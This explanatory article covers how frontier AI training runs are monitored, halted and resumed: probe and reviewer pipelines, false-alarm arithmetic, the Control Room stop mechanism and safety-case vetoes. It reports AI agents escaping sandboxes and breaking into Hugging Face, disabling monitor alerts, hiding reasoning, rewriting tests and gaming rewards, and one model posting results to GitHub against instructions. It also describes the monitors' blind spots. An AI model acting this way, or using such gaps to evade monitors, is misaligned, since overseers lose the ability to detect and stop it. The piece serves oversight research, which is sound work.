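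The same thing could happen in GRPO. For example, a model might make eight attempts at a programming task. Four are honest, and two of those pass. The other four use a forbidden shortcut. A monitor stops three of these but misses the fourth, which passes. If the developer deletes the three stopped attempts, the average score of the remaining five is 0.6, and each pass gets an advantage of +0.82 and each failure −1.22. The advantages of the honest attempts add up to −0.82, while the remaining shortcut attempt gets +0.82, so the update favors the shortcut.

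If the developer keeps the stopped attempts and scores them 0, the totals become +1.03 for honest work and −1.03 for the shortcut. This is much better, but the one shortcut attempt that the monitor missed still gets +1.29, so the update also reinforces whatever distinguished that attempt from the three that the monitor caught. The Road Runner agent ended up in the corner of the screen in roughly this way.

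Halting and rolling back the whole run avoids this comparison between attempts, but developers can introduce a similar bias. If they return to a checkpoint after every alarm and try again until no alarm sounds, they will keep either a model that behaves better or one that is harder to catch.

A language model may also know about halts without having experienced one in training, because its training text describes them. Orseau and Armstrong left for future work a related case in which an agent is told in advance that it will be interrupted. They wanted such an agent to prepare for the interruption without resisting it, and thought this might require a completely different solution.

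## Who or what watches frontier training runs today?

On-call engineers watched the run when Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in the winter of 2021–22. Much of their logbook, which Meta later published, concerns hardware failures. These led to at least 35 manual restarts during the run, which lasted about two months on 992 processors. When the loss suddenly climbed, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the parameters) and resumed training. They often halted the run and rolled it back so that training could continue. They had no transcripts to read because this was pretraining.

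Frontier runs still need such engineers. When a model uses tools during an RL run, someone also needs to look at what it does, but it produces far more than people can read. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) predicted that manual monitoring "almost certainly won't scale", giving the example of a person trying to check more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. OpenAI therefore has software read the transcripts first. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, another model now watches every frontier model that OpenAI trains and can order a stop.

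### Where OpenAI was looking before July

OpenAI already had monitors before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It concentrated them on internal use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs. It considered these its riskiest work because they can combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. Some other jobs that used tools ran without monitors.

The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI reports that the break-in began in one of those jobs, an internal cybersecurity evaluation. A model can do the same things with its tools during an evaluation as during training, and a test of hacking skill encourages it to use them for hacking. Evaluations are still easy to rank below training because they don't change the model's parameters.

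Even where the monitors were running, they also had gaps. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, each sent a researcher into OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 to assess the system as it was up to July 21. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the vulnerabilities and is still working on one, according to Diario TI. METR first wrote that all were fixed, then corrected this on October 29. METR and Redwood had not verified any of the fixes when they published their summary on October 22. OpenAI received a 61-page report but the public got only a broad summary, so outsiders have little idea how easy the gaps were to exploit.

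### How the pipeline works

The system that OpenAI described on August 18 starts inside the model. To produce each token, a model computes a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. An activation classifier, or probe, takes some of these numbers and returns a score for a pattern that developers consider worrying. In its simplest form, a probe computes

score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labeled examples. The model has to compute h anyway, so a simple probe adds little cost. OpenAI runs its classifiers at every sampled token.

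When a classifier flags a case, the software passes it to automated investigators that use more computing power. They examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. They look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI required this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After deciding on August 7 that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company extended the rule to everything Astra did with tools. By late October, OpenAI was also monitoring most of the work of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Diario TI.

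A more detailed OpenAI post on October 29 describes a different process for the most important training runs. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, traffic from frontier RL runs skips the probes and goes straight to a language model for review. The article attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which probably means they would flag too much of this traffic.

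The reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn. It also does so whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work to make room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. An agent may do a lot in a single turn, so OpenAI is moving toward a check at least every 30 minutes.

If the reviewer flags something, an investigator agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, check the purpose of the task and run code in an isolated environment. It needs this context because a command that would normally be an attack can be part of the assignment, as in a hacking exercise where the model is supposed to break into a practice server.

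OpenAI uses one investigator to look for security breaches, such as an escape from a sandbox, and another to collect behavior that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger. In RL runs and other sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records. A network log could show that a program the agent started is still sending data, which the transcript may not show.

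The software alerts a person only after these stages. According to NDTV Profit, when paging is on, a high-priority security alert typically reaches the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert.

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as generating the outputs it covers, with large differences between jobs. A run that used a million processor-hours to generate samples would need about 200,000 more to monitor them. Monitoring is a smaller share of total training compute, because updating the parameters also takes compute. The estimate predates the October post and may no longer fit frontier runs if all their traffic now goes to a language model for monitoring.

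### Why a flagged sample keeps its reward

Training does not pause for monitoring. If a monitor flags a sample, OpenAI still trains on it with its reward unchanged. In the earlier example of eight attempts to repair a program, an attempt that passed by rewriting the tests would keep its advantage of +1.73 even if a monitor flagged it.

A model that loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals bad behavior can learn to hide the behavior instead of stopping it. OpenAI says it has seen this happen, so it tries to keep the monitors, which see the reasoning, separate from the graders, which set the reward.

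OpenAI's guidelines for RL, published in late September, follow the same principle. According to The Indian Express, they recommend adjusting graders to penalize models that exploit their test environments, but advise against letting automated graders see the models' reasoning. A grader therefore has less information than a monitor, so it may keep rewarding a form of cheating that OpenAI already knows about until someone repairs the grader or halts the run. OpenAI has also disclosed that graders accidentally had access to the reasoning in some RL training for its recent models.

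### What people still read

The September guidelines also call for manual review and quality checks of the training data, as well as cleaning by AI agents. Reviewers can read the RL tasks and the tests that will score the samples before training, though not the samples themselves. This is probably a better use of their time than reading random transcripts, because a single test that the model can rewrite could spoil thousands of attempts, and a reviewer who finds it beforehand prevents that.

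The guidelines recommend keeping tamper-proof transcripts, for instance in write-once storage, for investigations after an incident. The Indian Express mentions preventing accidental edits, but tamper-proofing also guards against changes by the agents themselves. In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts during two coding tasks. The company said it had no satisfying explanation yet (quoted in Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). If an agent can disable an alert but can't change the transcript, a person can still discover later what it did.

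Training transcripts can also reveal the developer's own mistakes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, describes "answer thrashing," seen in some training transcripts, in which the model worked out one answer, went back and forth in apparent distress and then gave another. In one example, it correctly arrived at 24 but kept writing 48, because training had rewarded the wrong answer. This would appear as a success on the reward curve, and it contains nothing that a monitor for break-ins is meant to flag. A person who reads the transcript and checks the math can see that the answer key is wrong.

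At OpenAI, alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour, but alerts from other traffic page them only during working hours. Paging is off for internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Diario TI says false alarms are the reason. In ordinary use, the person who assigned the task can handle some alerts. In July, OpenAI described a monitor that pauses a long session and prompts the user to review it. A training run has no user, so a staff member has to respond.

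### How accurate are the monitors?

OpenAI's October post gives no detection rates. The company tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It found that monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those running on Terra or Luna, two other GPT-5.6 models, partly because OpenAI had optimized the monitoring prompt for Sol. That choice suggests that OpenAI also uses Sol for daily monitoring, which would mean that an older model monitors Astra.

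An earlier OpenAI study of coding agents did report its monitors' recall. A monitor that read a model's reasoning as well as its actions caught 95% of certain blatant hacks, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%. But the researchers had already identified these hacks, so a monitor could do very well on this test and still miss a kind of cheating that nobody has described.

OpenAI also reports that when it replayed the July break-in with the new monitors running, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In September, it says, the monitors flagged a real escape during a training run within 15 minutes.

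The replay is fairly weak evidence because OpenAI ran it on a system it had expanded in response to the same incident. The September catch is stronger evidence because it happened live. Even so, a monitor that catches only half of incidents would have a 50% chance of catching any single one, and nobody can count the incidents that no monitor noticed.

To find out what its monitoring probes miss, OpenAI sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the reviewer. If the reviewer finds k real problems in that sample, the probes have probably missed about k/0.05, or 20 times k, in all.

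This works much better for common problems than for rare ones. Suppose the probes can't detect some kind of misbehavior and it occurs ten times. The chance that at least one case lands in the sample is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Raising that chance to 95% would take 59 cases. The sample also doesn't measure what the reviewer misses, and in frontier RL the reviewer is the first to see everything.

### One million transcripts

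Even a very accurate monitor can bury people in false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose a training run produces 1,000,000 transcripts, and 10 of them contain something serious enough to justify a halt. The monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it flags one harmless transcript in 1,000. It will catch 9 or 10 of the bad transcripts, along with

0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

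harmless ones. A person who opens an alert has less than a 1% chance of finding a real problem.

In general, the share of alerts that are real is

pR / (pR + (1 − p)F),

where p is the share of transcripts that are bad, R is the recall and F is the false-alarm rate. Raising R from 95% to 100% hardly changes the result, because the false alarms still dominate. To make half the alerts real, F would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

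Monitoring in several stages can get much closer to that rate than a single monitor can. The table below starts with the same million transcripts and uses invented rates for a broad first screen, a reviewer and an investigator.

| Stage | Harmless transcripts it passes on | Bad transcripts it passes on | Harmless ones left | Bad ones left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 999,990 | 10 |
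| Broad screen | 5% | 99% | about 50,000 | 9.9 |
| Reviewer | 2% | 95% | about 1,000 | 9.4 |
| Investigator | 2% | 95% | about 20 | 8.9 |

People now receive about 29 alerts, and nearly a third are real, but the system misses about one bad transcript on average instead of half of one. A later stage can't recover what an earlier one discarded, so it makes sense that OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as much as possible and calls for high recall in its guidelines.

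At these rates, if a run skipped the broad screen, as OpenAI's frontier RL runs do, the other two stages would send people about 400 false alarms instead of 20 and catch an average of 9.0 bad transcripts instead of 8.9. OpenAI's extra comparison with network logs might remove many of those false alarms.

The multiplication is also optimistic, because it is correct only if the investigator is no more likely to misjudge a harmless transcript that the reviewer misjudged than any other harmless transcript. If one language model mistakes a transcript for a break-in, another may well do the same, especially if both come from the same company.

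OpenAI has released real numbers for monitoring its internal coding agents, though not for training runs. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the monitor examined tens of millions of transcripts in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, which called for human review, and none triggered the highest level. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, moderate alerts were at most one in 20,000, or 0.005%. That is one-twentieth of the false-alarm rate in the example, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests.

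People can handle 1,000 alerts in five months, about seven a day. The low number is reassuring only if the monitor caught most of what it should have flagged, because a monitor that never flags anything has no false alarms. METR and Redwood later found that an agent could have kept hundreds of actions out of OpenAI's internal monitoring. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't said how often the new stop system has ended a job or how many false alerts led to an intervention.

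A single accuracy score can also hide the number of false alarms. To help other developers measure how well monitors can read their models, OpenAI has published datasets and code for a metric called g-mean². G-mean is a standard term for the geometric mean of the recall and the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves alone, so its square is

R × (1 − F).

The monitor in the example scores 0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 0.95. If its false-alarm rate rose to 5%, it would still score 0.90, but it would send people 50,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. The metric is useful for comparing models or training methods, but someone who has to staff an on-call rotation needs to know F.

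### When the model gives less away

How well a monitor works also depends on the model it watches. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I'll cheat here" in its reasoning is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. In 2025, OpenAI found that its models often stated such plans, sometimes writing "Let's hack."

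Astra may be harder to monitor by reading its reasoning. OpenAI says its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. A transcript that shows no problems is therefore weaker evidence that there are none, though this doesn't mean Astra is hiding anything.

For example, suppose 1% of transcripts involve a plan to cheat, and honest transcripts always look clean. If a cheating model keeps the plan out of its reasoning 10% of the time, the chance that a clean transcript hides a plan is

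(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99) ≈ 0.1%.

If the model can do so 80% of the time, a clean transcript only lowers the chance from 1% to 0.8%, so the reviewer would learn very little from reading it.

This is a particular concern for frontier RL, where the probes on the model's internal activity aren't the first screen. The reviewer can still see the model's actions, and the network logs provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. But in the older coding study, recall was much lower when the monitor saw only the actions.

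OpenAI says it has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities increase, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, have proposed that developers agree on limits to their models' capabilities and prove that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each limit. OpenAI wants the test for the first limit to focus on how well models can be monitored. This is sensible if people will rely on monitors to know when to halt a run. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

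For now, OpenAI mostly assesses its own monitorability, both during training and before deployment. On November 16, it signed agreements with four independent assessors, who are starting to check some of this work and whose access can include checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they won't have the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September.

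Two of the assessors will look closely at training. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will focus on monitoring and debugging training runs. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test, among other claims, whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to work against the company. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable. So readers may learn whether Apollo trusts the monitors but not see the recall and false-alarm rates behind that judgment.

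## Who may halt a run, and how is it done?

OpenAI expects the staff who answer its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, according to its August 2026 post on pacing model development.

### What the 30-minute rule changes

If the staff are still unsure after half an hour whether an alert is real, OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the run. The rule makes a difference only in this case, because any sensible rule would have the staff pause for a real alert and carry on after a false one.

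Suppose 30 alerts arrive over several months, 10 of them real, and staff can settle half of the real alerts and half of the false ones in time. They confirm 5 real alerts and dismiss 10 false ones, which leaves 15 undecided. Under OpenAI's rule, they pause for the 5 confirmed alerts and all 15 undecided ones, so they stop every real problem but also make 10 mistaken pauses. If they had to prove an alert real before pausing, they would make no mistaken pauses, but 5 real problems would continue.

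Whether that is a good trade depends on the costs. Let q be the chance that an undecided alert is real, L the damage that continuing would do if it is, and c the cost of a pause. Pausing is better when

q × L > c.

In the example q is 5/15, so a pause is worthwhile if the damage it might prevent exceeds three times the cost of the pause. If idle processors cost $20,000 an hour (an invented figure), an hour's pause is worthwhile when that damage exceeds $60,000. A break-in at another company could easily cost more than that.

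The first of the rule's two weak points is that the activity continues while staff check it, so for the first half hour the burden is still on whoever wants to stop it. That delay would have been acceptable in July, because in OpenAI's replay of that month's break-in, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A faster attack would leave less time for checking.

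The rule also depends on people following it. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams together, but the post doesn't explain who decides if they disagree. The word "conclusively" suggests that one unconvinced team should be enough for a pause, but this is only an inference. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes a case in September, about a month after the post, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot. A person began reviewing the alert within three minutes, but there was confusion about whether to stop the run, and it continued for two and a half hours before someone ended it by hand. If this alert had the highest priority, staff took about five times as long to stop the run as the rule allows.

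### Permission to start or continue

OpenAI's guidelines for RL, published on September 29, nine days after that incident, would require a decision before any alert. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜淑情, a team should write a safety case before it starts or continues a frontier RL run. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. This one should cover how the training will affect the model's behavior, how the sandbox will contain the model and how monitors will watch it.

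Another member of staff then writes a dissent, identifying flaws in the safety case and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi's summary of the guidelines lists this step as a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that a plan has failed and work out why. The dissent is useful because the people who write the safety case usually want the run to go ahead, and a reviewer who reads only their argument may not think of what they left out.

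The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. An individual veto catches more bad runs than a majority vote, but it also blocks more good ones. Suppose that a safety case has a fatal flaw and that each of the three has an independent 50% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of them vetoes the run is

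1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%,

while the chance that two or more object is only 50%. But if each of them would wrongly object to 5% of sound runs, individual vetoes would block about 14% of sound runs and a majority vote less than 1%.

The real benefit is probably smaller, because the reviewers aren't independent. They read the same safety case, and an omission in it can mislead all of them. The dissent gives them a second document with different information, which may help more than a fourth reviewer would.

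thezvi would also like the board and members of the technical staff to hold vetoes, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, an older commentary on the company's safety rules, proposes that each of four groups have a "big red button" to halt work immediately in an emergency, until people have had time to consider the matter properly. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but couldn't block it. Technical staff are likely to see a problem in a live run before a vice president does, so there is a good case for giving them a button even if they have no veto over the start.

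The guidelines also make the senior managers in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and make this part of their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to prevent incidents, and perhaps also to describe the ones that happen as minor.

A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, much as Toyota's line stops when nobody solves a worker's problem in time. But acknowledging an alert may take only a click. In September, a person was looking at the alert within three minutes, so a timer might well not have stopped the run. A developer therefore needs both the automatic pause, in case nobody answers, and the 30-minute rule, in case people answer but can't decide what to do.

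The last provision is a plan for pausing all affected runs at once, because a new security hole can invalidate many safety cases on the same day. If 40 runs use the same type of sandbox and someone finds a way out of it, all 40 safety cases rest on a false assumption, even for runs that have raised no alert. To carry out the plan, the developer has to know what each run depends on, and staff have to be able to stop a run even if they have never seen its code.

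### Which of these rules are in force?

In August, OpenAI described the 30-minute rule as part of its current system, but it worded most of the September guidelines as recommendations. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, published the same day as the guidelines, reports that OpenAI had begun putting them into practice and expected to keep adjusting them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI models as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

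By November, the safety case had become a requirement. OpenAI says that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved one (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). An approved safety case may still fall well short of the standard OpenAI is aiming for.

The automatic stop has also been partly put into practice. Diario TI reports that the monitoring system can now stop a job by itself, depending on how serious a problem is. It is unclear whether OpenAI has connected the timer for unacknowledged alerts, which is a separate trigger, to the same mechanism. The September announcement is still the best public evidence for the dissents, vetoes and performance reviews.

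### How Control Room cuts off a run

Researchers used to halt a job either through its own code, which limited how well this worked, or by finding and shutting down the machines it ran on. Control Room, which OpenAI announced on November 9, can halt a job without relying on the job's code. It has three parts. The workload is the job itself, such as an RL experiment or an evaluation. The inference engine is the software that runs a model on the processors and produces its output. The Control Room service keeps a list of jobs and determines which may continue to receive output.

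ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code asks Control Room for an identifier. The request links the job to an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job wants output from a model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine along with the request.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether that job may still run. If it may, the engine generates the output and sends it back.
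4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room, which marks the identifier as stopped.
5. The job's code may go on asking for output. When an engine next checks the identifier, Control Room refuses permission, and the engine refuses the request.

One job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs. Control Room halts a job by its identifier instead of stopping an engine, so every engine rejects that job while other people's jobs continue normally. If an engineer had to switch off a shared engine to stop one suspicious run, they would also interrupt unrelated work, and might hesitate to do it.

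OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it constantly. A stop function in that code would work only if every team had included it and nobody had broken it since. But OpenAI's research uses very few versions of the inference software, so a central team can keep a check in all of them.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds. *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, in The Indian Express, quotes OpenAI as measuring this from when Control Room receives the instruction to when "further progress is no longer possible". OpenAI attributes the delay to caching. An engine that handles 100 requests a second for one job would have to check for permission 3,500 times in 35 seconds if it checked on every request, but it can check once if it stores the answer and reuses it. If an engine receives permission just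 before someone stops the job, it will keep using that answer until it expires.

If permissions last the full 35 seconds and engines renew them at random moments, a single engine will stop after 17.5 seconds on average. A job spread over 20 engines continues until the last permission expires, which takes on average

35 × 20/21 ≈ 33 seconds.

Large runs will therefore usually take close to the maximum time to stop. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. It could have the engines check every request, which would mean far more traffic, or have Control Room send a cancellation to every engine as soon as someone stops a job. With cancellations, the engines would still need permissions that expire, in case a message got lost.

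Control Room stops a model's output, but not programs the model has already started. If an agent has started a program that copies files to another computer, the program can finish without the model, so staff would also have to cut off the network or shut down the sandbox. Control Room probably can't stop pretraining either, because pretraining needs no samples from an engine. Engineers have to stop the training job itself.

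### What happens if Control Room fails?

If Control Room stops working, the engines reject all requests from research jobs until it is back. Engineers call this failing closed, and it prevents anyone, including an intruder or an agent, from restarting a halted job by crashing the service that halted it. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on frontier models when OpenAI announced the system, and that the company planned to extend it to the rest of its research within days.

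An outage of Control Room would leave every covered research job without output, and even a service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to keep Control Room reliable. An outage also tempts a researcher with a deadline to run a model some other way, so OpenAI uses agents and scripts to search its infrastructure continuously for inference engines started without Control Room, by mistake or on purpose.

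Failing closed doesn't protect against a broken monitor. Requests are refused when Control Room is down, but while it is working, it continues to give permission unless a monitor signals it to stop a job. If an agent turned off some of a monitor's alerts, as OpenAI's agents have done, Control Room could let a dangerous job keep running. The engines could close this gap by also requiring a recent signal that the job's monitor is working, and refusing output without one.

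So far, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own claims about the 35-second figure and the system's reliability. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* notes that no independent body has published a check of either.

### Who can give the order?

Clubic reports that the monitoring software may stop an experiment without waiting for a human opinion if the case is serious enough. This is the right design for a system that has to act at night, since a mistaken halt usually wastes only time and a person can review it in the morning.

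It is less clear who can stop a run. ETV Bharat refers to "a person", Clubic to an engineer and CIOL to a researcher. If any researcher can stop any run, Control Room is quite close to Toyota's cord. It is less like the cord if researchers can stop only their own runs and a small on-call team can stop the rest, because few people could then stop any given run.

None of these accounts mentions contract labelers, for whom Ziegler and colleagues first proposed a cord. A labeler who receives a weekly batch of comparisons from a vendor would have little use for a 35-second stop, because by then the model that produced the samples may have changed many times or its run may have ended. But the job identifiers could make a slower version fairly easy to build. A developer could attach the identifier to every sample it sends out and give labelers a button that reports the identifier to the on-call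 staff. The staff could then find the right job immediately, and the labeler wouldn't have to know anything about the run.

### Officers and boards

The officers who can veto a run rank above the people who answer alerts, and it matters whom they report to. In August 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW that the leaders of its research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson was responding to a report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical commentary by aidatumpoint, says the safety teams report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer.

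If both accounts are right, the head of safety probably reports, directly or indirectly, to the research leaders whose training runs she is supposed to judge. They could ordinarily overrule her, so a formal veto would be valuable, but it would also be awkward to use against a run they wanted.

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The company's November 2026 post on managing frontier risk describes a similar arrangement for each stage of a model's development, but says only that the group "may" review a decision.

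OpenAI's internal committee can delay a model's release until it meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. This power doesn't necessarily extend to stopping the run that produces the model. *Not For Private Gain* (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the nonprofit's control goes further. State attorneys general obtained commitments from OpenAI about its safety and security decisions, and the report says the nonprofit kept total control over these decisions. The report includes among them how staff supervise an unreleased model and how soon they resume training after an incident.

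On that reading, the board committee could presumably order a halt, but it is unlikely to do so within 30 minutes of an alert. Its authority would be more useful for slower decisions, such as whether to start a very large run. The September guidelines would give the committee access to the safety cases, and would give auditors enough access to check whether the claims in them are true.

After OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behavior that might require one, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Outsiders can't easily assess this claim, because a company with good guardrails and a company with poor monitoring would both see few reasons to stop. Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any safety incident, according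 to InfoCom. A planned delay needs no alert, on-call staff or Control Room, because the run has not started.

### What has to be shown before a run resumes

OpenAI has restarted work several times in 2026, and it asked for different evidence each time. After the July break-in, it stopped frontier models from producing output in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly soon restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, then examined the workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first. Many jobs involving Astra had to stay paused until engineers moved them to stricter environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

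These conditions are comparatively easy to check because they concern the environment and not the model. For example, OpenAI's new network controls are supposed to ensure that breaking into one job or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet. An engineer can test that by attacking the system.

The company set a stricter condition for its largest planned RL run, saying on August 18 that the run would stay on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations tested the safeguards and provided more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and emphasizes higher standards for the training environment. It doesn't identify a particular alignment result that led to the restart.

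Some reported results are encouraging. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the July break-in began and added honeypots, decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

A clean result only puts an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves. If a model does nothing wrong in n independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). After 300 clean tests, the rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 cases in a run with a million similar attempts. The paused run was also meant to produce future versions of Astra, whose behavior further RL could change. Tests of the current model can't show how those versions will behave, so a decision to restart also has to rest on the sandbox, the monitors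 and the ability to stop the run again.

After the September incident, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It resumed training on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, The Insider reports. This condition is easy to state and test, and it removes a route that an agent has used, but it doesn't show that agents have stopped looking for others.

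A fourth method is to replay old failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. In July, before restoring limited internal access to a model built for long tasks, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations and added a monitor that reads whole sessions. It then reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. Passing a replay is a good minimum requirement, because a safeguard that can't catch known failures isn't ready, but it doesn't show whether the safeguard would catch new ones.

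When that monitor pauses a task, the user decides when to resume it. This is convenient for false alarms in office work, but it lets the person who wants the task finished decide whether it is safe to continue. The September guidelines suggest a stricter arrangement for training runs. They require a safety case for continuing a run as well as for starting one, so the senior reviewers should be able to veto a restart. A job restarted from a checkpoint would presumably also need a new Control Room identifier, which requires an approved safety case.

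The guidelines also call for investigating the cause of any serious misalignment. Researchers might repeat part of the training without one component to see whether the behavior disappears, or put the model in the same situation many times to see how often it goes wrong. If they find that a faulty grader rewarded the behavior, they can repair the grader before resuming. The model may learn the same behavior again if they restart without knowing the cause.

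Developers use models to write training data for other models and to grade those models' answers, so a misaligned model may have influenced several other runs by the time someone halts its own. Rolling back and restarting the original run, even carefully, does not undo that influence. OpenAI's guidelines say developers should be able to trace all such uses of a model and, if necessary, remove their effects. This could mean halting and rolling back runs in which no monitor has raised an alert.

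## What happened in 2026 when runs had to be stopped?

In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to a reviewer who didn't exist. Some of its tasks mentioned a reviewer, and it had begun to address "the reviewer" in code comments and replies on tasks that didn't. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned this behavior and changed the environments to prevent it from recurring.

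Of the year's disclosed cases, this one is closest to what Ziegler and colleagues had in mind when they proposed a cord for stopping training. Strange text appeared in samples from a live run, and Anthropic acted while a rollback could still undo the damage. Anthropic says only that "we noticed", so it is unclear whether a person reading samples saw the text first or software flagged it.

### Anthropic's month of repairs

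The company had a larger problem in the spring, when its teams were building RL environments for training faster than it could check them. Each environment combines tasks with the computer setup in which the model attempts them and the grader that scores it. Software reviewed every environment before and during training, but people had to rule on each one it flagged, and they couldn't keep up. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in some runs, a mistake that OpenAI has made too.

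In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from broken tasks to graders that a model could fool, and reinstated them only after repairs. The freeze applied to edits, and Anthropic doesn't say how much training continued during it.

Some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed the monitors' correct flags as false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

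### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's first disclosed pause of the year involved a model that employees were already using on a limited basis. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During the internal use, it did things that OpenAI's tests had not caught.

In one case, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The public benchmark it was working on asked participants to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting past its sandbox and posted them there. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leaked idea was a harmless improvement to a training method, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

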